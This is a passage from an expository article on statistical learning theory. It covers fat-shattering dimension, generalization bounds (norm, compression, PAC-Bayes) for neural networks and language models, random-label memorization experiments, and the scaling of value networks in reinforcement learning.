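Besides the non-decreasing functions, they also give the class of all functions on the positive integers whose value at x lies between 0 and e^(−x). Its pseudo-dimension is infinite because any gap between values counts, however small, and there is one at every x. Fat-shattering at margin θ requires a gap of at least 2θ, which is possible only at integers up to ln(1/(2θ)). The fat-shattering dimension is therefore 3 at margin 0.01 and 8 at margin 0.0001.

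### The exact scales

In the 1997 theorem, a finite dimension at margin θ guarantees accuracy only to within 24θ. In 1998, Peter Bartlett and Philip Long reduced the gap between the necessary and sufficient scales to a factor of 2.

Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*, closed it. With the margin θ measured on each side of the threshold, three statements are equivalent for a bounded class:

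- The fat-shattering dimension is finite at every margin above θ.
- Sample averages come within 2θ + ε of the true averages, for every ε > 0, once there are enough records.
- Some learner has an average absolute error within θ + ε of the best function in the class, for every ε > 0, once there are enough records.

The class of all functions from the positive integers to [0.4, 0.6] shows where the two scales come from. It shatters every set at margin 0.1 but no set at a larger margin. A function's sample and true averages can differ by 0.2, the whole width of the range, but a learner that always predicts 0.5 is never more than 0.1 worse than the best function.

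Earlier proofs lost the factor of 2 because they counted functions that are far apart from each other. Aiyer and colleagues build a cover directly. For functions with values in an interval of length R, they label a point "yes" where a function is at least θ above the middle, "no" where it is at least θ below, and leave it blank in between. By a known theorem, relatively few yes/no patterns are enough to fill in the blanks. The pattern that matches a function's labels confines it to an interval of length R/2 + θ at every point. With R = 1 and θ = 0.1, repeating this step shrinks the length from 1 to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and so on, approaching 0.2, so the midpoints of the intervals end up within just over 0.1 of the function.

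Learning with an excess error of ε beyond the scale requires on the order of d/ε² records, up to logarithms, where d is the fat-shattering dimension. The previous bound for learning at this scale had ε³ instead of ε². Aiyer and colleagues also prove that uniform convergence at a given scale carries over to averages and maxima of functions from several bounded classes. For bounded classes, this removes the pseudo-dimension's difficulty with sums.

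A bound that uses one margin can still overestimate the number of samples needed. *Prediction, Learning, Uniform Convergence, and Scale-sensitive Dimensions* (Bartlett and Long, 2023), a corrected version of the 1998 paper, gives a sample size of order 1/ε² times the dimension at margin ε/5, up to logarithmic factors. For non-decreasing functions, the dimension grows like 1/ε, so the bound grows like 1/ε³. Chaining, which combines covers at all scales, gives 1/ε².

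### When the outcomes contain no noise

If the data give the exact values of a function in the class, the class may be learnable even when its fat-shattering dimension is infinite. *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression* (Attias, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) describes such a class, in which a single observed value identifies the function.

A simple example uses a list h₁, h₂, … of all functions on the positive integers that equal 1 at finitely many numbers and 0 elsewhere. Let fₙ = 0.75 · hₙ + 2^(−n)/8. The functions fₙ shatter every finite set at margin 0.3, so uniform convergence fails. But the term 2^(−n)/8 is different for every n, so one record with an exact value of fₙ is enough to identify n and learn the function perfectly.

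Attias and colleagues showed that a class is learnable from exact values if and only if a different dimension, the one-inclusion-graph dimension, is finite at every scale θ. Its definition uses a graph in which each vertex is the list of values that one function takes on n points. An edge joins all the lists that agree everywhere except at one point. To predict the value at that point, a learner that has seen the other n − 1 values picks one list on the edge. The dimension at scale θ is the largest n for which, however the learner picks, its predictions for some function are off by more than θ at over a third of the points.

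Bartlett and Long's corrected theorem bounds the expected error when the examples give exact function values. It uses a variant of the fat-shattering dimension in which all points share one threshold. This variant is 1 for non-decreasing functions, because none can be above the threshold at one point and below it at a later one. After 99 examples, a learner can therefore predict the next value of a non-decreasing function with an expected error of at most about 0.01.

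In most reinforcement learning problems, however, the regression targets contain noise from random next states. This noise hides any information encoded in the small digits of a function's values, so the fat-shattering dimension matters again.

### Scale and the size of the weights

Limiting the weights of linear functions does not change their pseudo-dimension, but it does limit their fat-shattering dimension. For inputs of length at most 1 and a weight vector of length at most R, Attias and Kontorovich cite a bound of (R/θ)² on the fat-shattering dimension at scale θ. This bound does not depend on the input dimension.

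To prove it, suppose the class shatters x₁, …, x_d at margin θ. Take a pattern with signs σᵢ, which are +1 for "above" and −1 for "below", and the opposite pattern. Let w and w′ be the weights that produce them. Adding up the inequalities for both patterns cancels the thresholds and leaves

(w − w′) · Σ σᵢxᵢ ≥ 2dθ.

For random signs, the squared length of Σ σᵢxᵢ is at most d on average, so some choice of signs makes its length at most √d. This gives 2θd ≤ 2R√d, so d ≤ (R/θ)². For pictures with 7,056 pixels, scaled to length at most 1, and R = 1, the fat-shattering dimension at margin 0.1 is at most 100, while the pseudo-dimension is 7,056.

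A coarse scale alone does not have this effect on neural networks. The value network with 4,545 parameters shatters at least 2,048 inputs even at margin 1/2, the largest possible for values between 0 and 1. The construction modifies the one for 4,096 inputs by using only the values 1 to 32 for the second coordinate i and pairing each of 32 units in the second hidden layer with another unit that computes max(0, 6(i − j) + 3). Subtracting the second unit of each pair removes the part of the output that is the same for all patterns, leaving +1 or −1 as the pattern requires. The output unit halves this and adds 1/2, which gives 1 or 0.

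### Billions of records for a small network

For a class with a pseudo-dimension of 107,250, Pollard's inequality requires about 8.3 billion records to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every sample average is within 0.1 of its true average. Common deep reinforcement learning programs learn to balance the pole in roughly 100,000 steps, using networks of about this size.

The comparison is rough. The steps of a training run are not independent records, and a policy can balance the pole even if its value estimates are off by more than 0.1. Much of the gap also comes from the proof and not from the network:

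| Bound on the 4,545-parameter class, accuracy 0.1 | Records |
|---|---|
| Pollard's inequality with the upper bound of 107,250 | 8.3 billion |
| Pollard's inequality with the lower bound of 4,096 | 319 million |
| Finite-class bound, 32 bits per parameter | 5 million |
| d/ε² with d = 4,096 and no constants | 410,000 |

The finite-class bound is the simplest of these and beats Pollard's inequality by a factor of more than 1,600 because its exponent is much better. The bound in the last row grows at the rate that Li, Long and Srinivasan proved to be the best possible. It is within a factor of about four of what is used in practice, so this network is not strong evidence against worst-case bounds. Strong evidence would require a network that can fit any labels on the whole dataset.

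### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made that case in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, then trained the same architectures with every label replaced by a random one. The table gives their results without explicit regularisation.

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
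|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

A bound that depends only on the function class and the sample size is the same for true and random labels. With random labels, Inception's test error exceeds its training error by 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least that large, even though the gap with true labels is 14 points. Sharper constants cannot make the bound tight for true labels, because the class contains functions that memorise the data.

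The effect also occurs on large datasets. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the images with random pixels, and the networks still fitted the labels.

They explain this by showing that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + D parameters can fit any n values on n distinct inputs with D coordinates. The hidden layer projects the inputs onto a line where they have distinct positions, and one ReLU starts between each pair of neighbours. The output weights can then be chosen one at a time, from left to right, to fit each value. With four coordinates and 4,545 parameters, such a network can fit any 2,270 values.

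*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that training cannot be confined to the same small, simple part of the class regardless of the data, because it could not then have fit random labels. The functions that training reaches depend on the data, so a useful bound has to depend on the data too.

Other experiments on image classifiers support this. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (*Escaping Parameter Space*, 2026) added a penalty that pushes apart a network's internal representations of images from the same class. On a dataset of house numbers, training accuracy stayed near 100% while test accuracy fell towards 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. Two networks with the same architecture and nearly the same training error can therefore generalise very differently.

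### Bounds for the network that training found

Norm-based bounds replace the number of parameters with the size of the trained weights, as the bound (R/θ)² does for linear functions. For deep networks, these bounds multiply the norms of the layers, and the product is usually enormous. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, computed a recent norm-based bound for a network with a test error of 5.84% on CIFAR-10 and got 3.8 · 10^21 percent. Training with the usual classification loss increases the weights, because larger weights make correct answers more confident. Squared-error regression, the usual loss for value networks, does not push the weights up in this way, but the bounds still multiply the layer norms.

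Compression bounds use the length of a description. Fix a code before seeing the data, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. A network with a code of L bits then gets a share 2^(−L) of the tolerated failure probability δ, and these shares add up to at most δ. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give, for losses in [0, 1] and all networks at once,

true error ≤ sample error + √( (L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

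This is the finite-class bound with a separate complexity term for each network, based on the number of bits needed to describe it. If the value network needs all 145,440 bits of its 32-bit parameters, an accuracy of 0.1 requires 5 million records. If training produces a network that compresses to 1,000 bits without losing accuracy, 34,800 records are enough. In fitted Q-iteration with reused data, the target depends on an earlier network, so the bound must include the bits for both networks, which raises the requirement from 34,800 to about 69,500 records.

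PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to random predictors. The learner fixes a distribution P over networks in advance and, after training, a distribution Q, for example the trained weights plus random noise. The average error of a network drawn from Q is at most

its average sample error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) ),

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. If noise in the weights barely changes the predictions, Q can be broad and the divergence small. A network of fixed weights with a code of L bits corresponds to a divergence of L · ln 2.

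PAC-Bayes bounds that rely on adding noise to every weight get looser as networks grow. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports a classical PAC-Bayes bound of 946.8% for a network with 4.2 million parameters whose test error is 0.82%. A new version that uses distributions over the data instead of the weights gives a bound of 8.78%.

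The next table compares bounds on CIFAR-10, where random guessing has an error of 90%.

| Bound | Source | Certified error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-based | Bazinet and colleagues | 3.8 · 10^21 % | 5.84% |
| Compression, with a surrogate | Bazinet and colleagues | 35.06% | 5.84% |
| PAC-Bayes, with a surrogate | Bazinet and colleagues | 28.13% | 5.84% |
| Held-out test of a surrogate | Bazinet and colleagues | 17.36% | 5.84% |
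| Held-out test of representations | Göring and colleagues | 12.4% | 4.3% |

A surrogate is a simpler network whose error is easier to bound. To bound the original network's error, Bazinet and colleagues bound the surrogate's error and add the rate at which the two networks disagree on unlabeled images. For the compression and PAC-Bayes bounds, they first train the surrogate on at least half of the training images, then compute the bound on other images. The compression surrogate hardly improves after this first stage, and the PAC-Bayes divergence is only 1.62, so these bounds are also close to held-out tests.

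Göring and colleagues train five more networks, each without a fifth of the data. For each network, they label new images by their nearest neighbours in its last hidden layer. They then measure how often these labels are wrong, how often they differ from the network's own labels, and how often the network's labels differ from those of the network trained on all the data. The sum of these three rates bounds the error of the network trained on all the data, and the bound does not include the number of parameters.

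An ordinary held-out test still gives a tighter bound on the error than these more elaborate methods. With an error of 4.3% on 10,000 fresh labeled images, Hoeffding's inequality alone bounds the true error at 5.5%. The other bounds are useful because they help explain why such large classes can be learned.

### Larger models with shorter descriptions

Language models give the clearest evidence that a model's size and its complexity are different. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first informative bounds for such models, including some with more than 800 million parameters, by compressing the difference between the initial and trained weights. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) stored each weight in a few bits and obtained bounds that improve as models grow.

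A code that stores every weight still grows with the number of weights. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) encode the training process instead. A student model generates candidate texts from its own distribution, and a teacher model trained on real data picks one for the student to learn from. The encoder and decoder can both regenerate the candidates from a shared random seed, so the code only has to record which one the teacher picked. This takes few bits when the student already resembles the teacher.

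The student ends up with a code of about one bit per parameter or less. With the standard 20 training tokens (pieces of text) per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the main term of the bound is then about 0.37 nats per token, compared with 1.5 at four bits per parameter. Uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats per token. The bound also has a smaller term that shrinks more slowly.

At a fixed loss, larger models compressed to fewer bits in total, whereas any bound based on the pseudo-dimension would give larger models weaker guarantees. The compression bound covers the student but not the teacher. Finding the code would take far too long, but the bound only requires that the code exist.

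*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the method to reinforcement learning. It compresses the update to a language model's pretrained weights to bound the model's reward after training on tasks with checkable answers. The bound concerns the policy and involves no value network.

### Larger value networks in practice

For value networks, the evidence comes from performance, and for years small networks seemed to do better. In a 2024 paper on mixtures of experts, Johan Obando-Ceron and colleagues noted that adding parameters in deep reinforcement learning often lowers the final score. That would fit the pseudo-dimension bounds, but changes to architecture and training have since reversed the pattern in many tasks.

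In 2022, Aviral Kumar and colleagues trained Q-functions on fixed data from 40 Atari games and found that performance improved with network size, up to 80 million parameters. In 2023, Max Schwarzer and colleagues scaled up the value network of an agent that plays each Atari game for only 100,000 steps, about two hours, and the agent exceeded human scores overall. Michal Nauman and colleagues found in 2024 that, for simulated robots, much larger critics (the networks that estimate action values) learn faster from the same number of steps if trained with strong regularisation. Kevin Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that deepening the networks of goal-reaching agents to as many as 1,024 layers improved performance by factors of 2 to 50.

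Two of the changes that made this possible are normalising the activations inside the network and replacing the squared error with a classification loss. Neither reduces the number of parameters, which suggests that the earlier failures came largely from training on targets that keep changing rather than from too much flexibility. The evidence is indirect, since these studies measure reward rather than the gap between sample and true error, and a larger network may also help by improving exploration or reducing approximation error.

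In a cleaner test with image classifiers, Göring and colleagues widened a network by factors of up to 32 while keeping the data the same. The test error peaked near the width at which the network could just fit all the training labels and then fell again, whereas a pseudo-dimension bound keeps rising with width.

### What the worst-case bounds still provide

The bounds are still true. Inception trained on random labels is an example of the failure they allow for, and a learner with no prior knowledge of its data cannot rule that failure out. For the small value network, the best worst-case order of growth is not far from what is seen in practice.

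The bounds also give rates that do not depend on the size of the class. For example, replacing the pseudo-dimension with a code length does not change the difference between n^(−1/6) in Munos and Szepesvári's analysis and n^(−1/2) in Chen and Jiang's, nor does it remove the factor 1/(1 − γ)² or the concentrability coefficient. It is therefore safer to use the bounds to compare two algorithms that use the same network than to compare two networks, which the bounds can rank incorrectly.

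Held-out data cannot always replace the class-wide bounds. Squared error on held-out data measures how well one fitted network predicts its targets, but it includes the noise in those targets, and the learner usually doesn't know how large that noise is. The data also come from the behaviour policy, so they contain no information about actions it never took.

The guarantees of pessimistic and optimistic algorithms also require the true function to be among those that fit the data well. To ensure this, the tolerance must be large enough to allow for the most misleading function in the class, even if gradient descent would never find it. A compression bound can give simple functions a tighter tolerance than complicated ones, but this helps only if the true value function has a short description.
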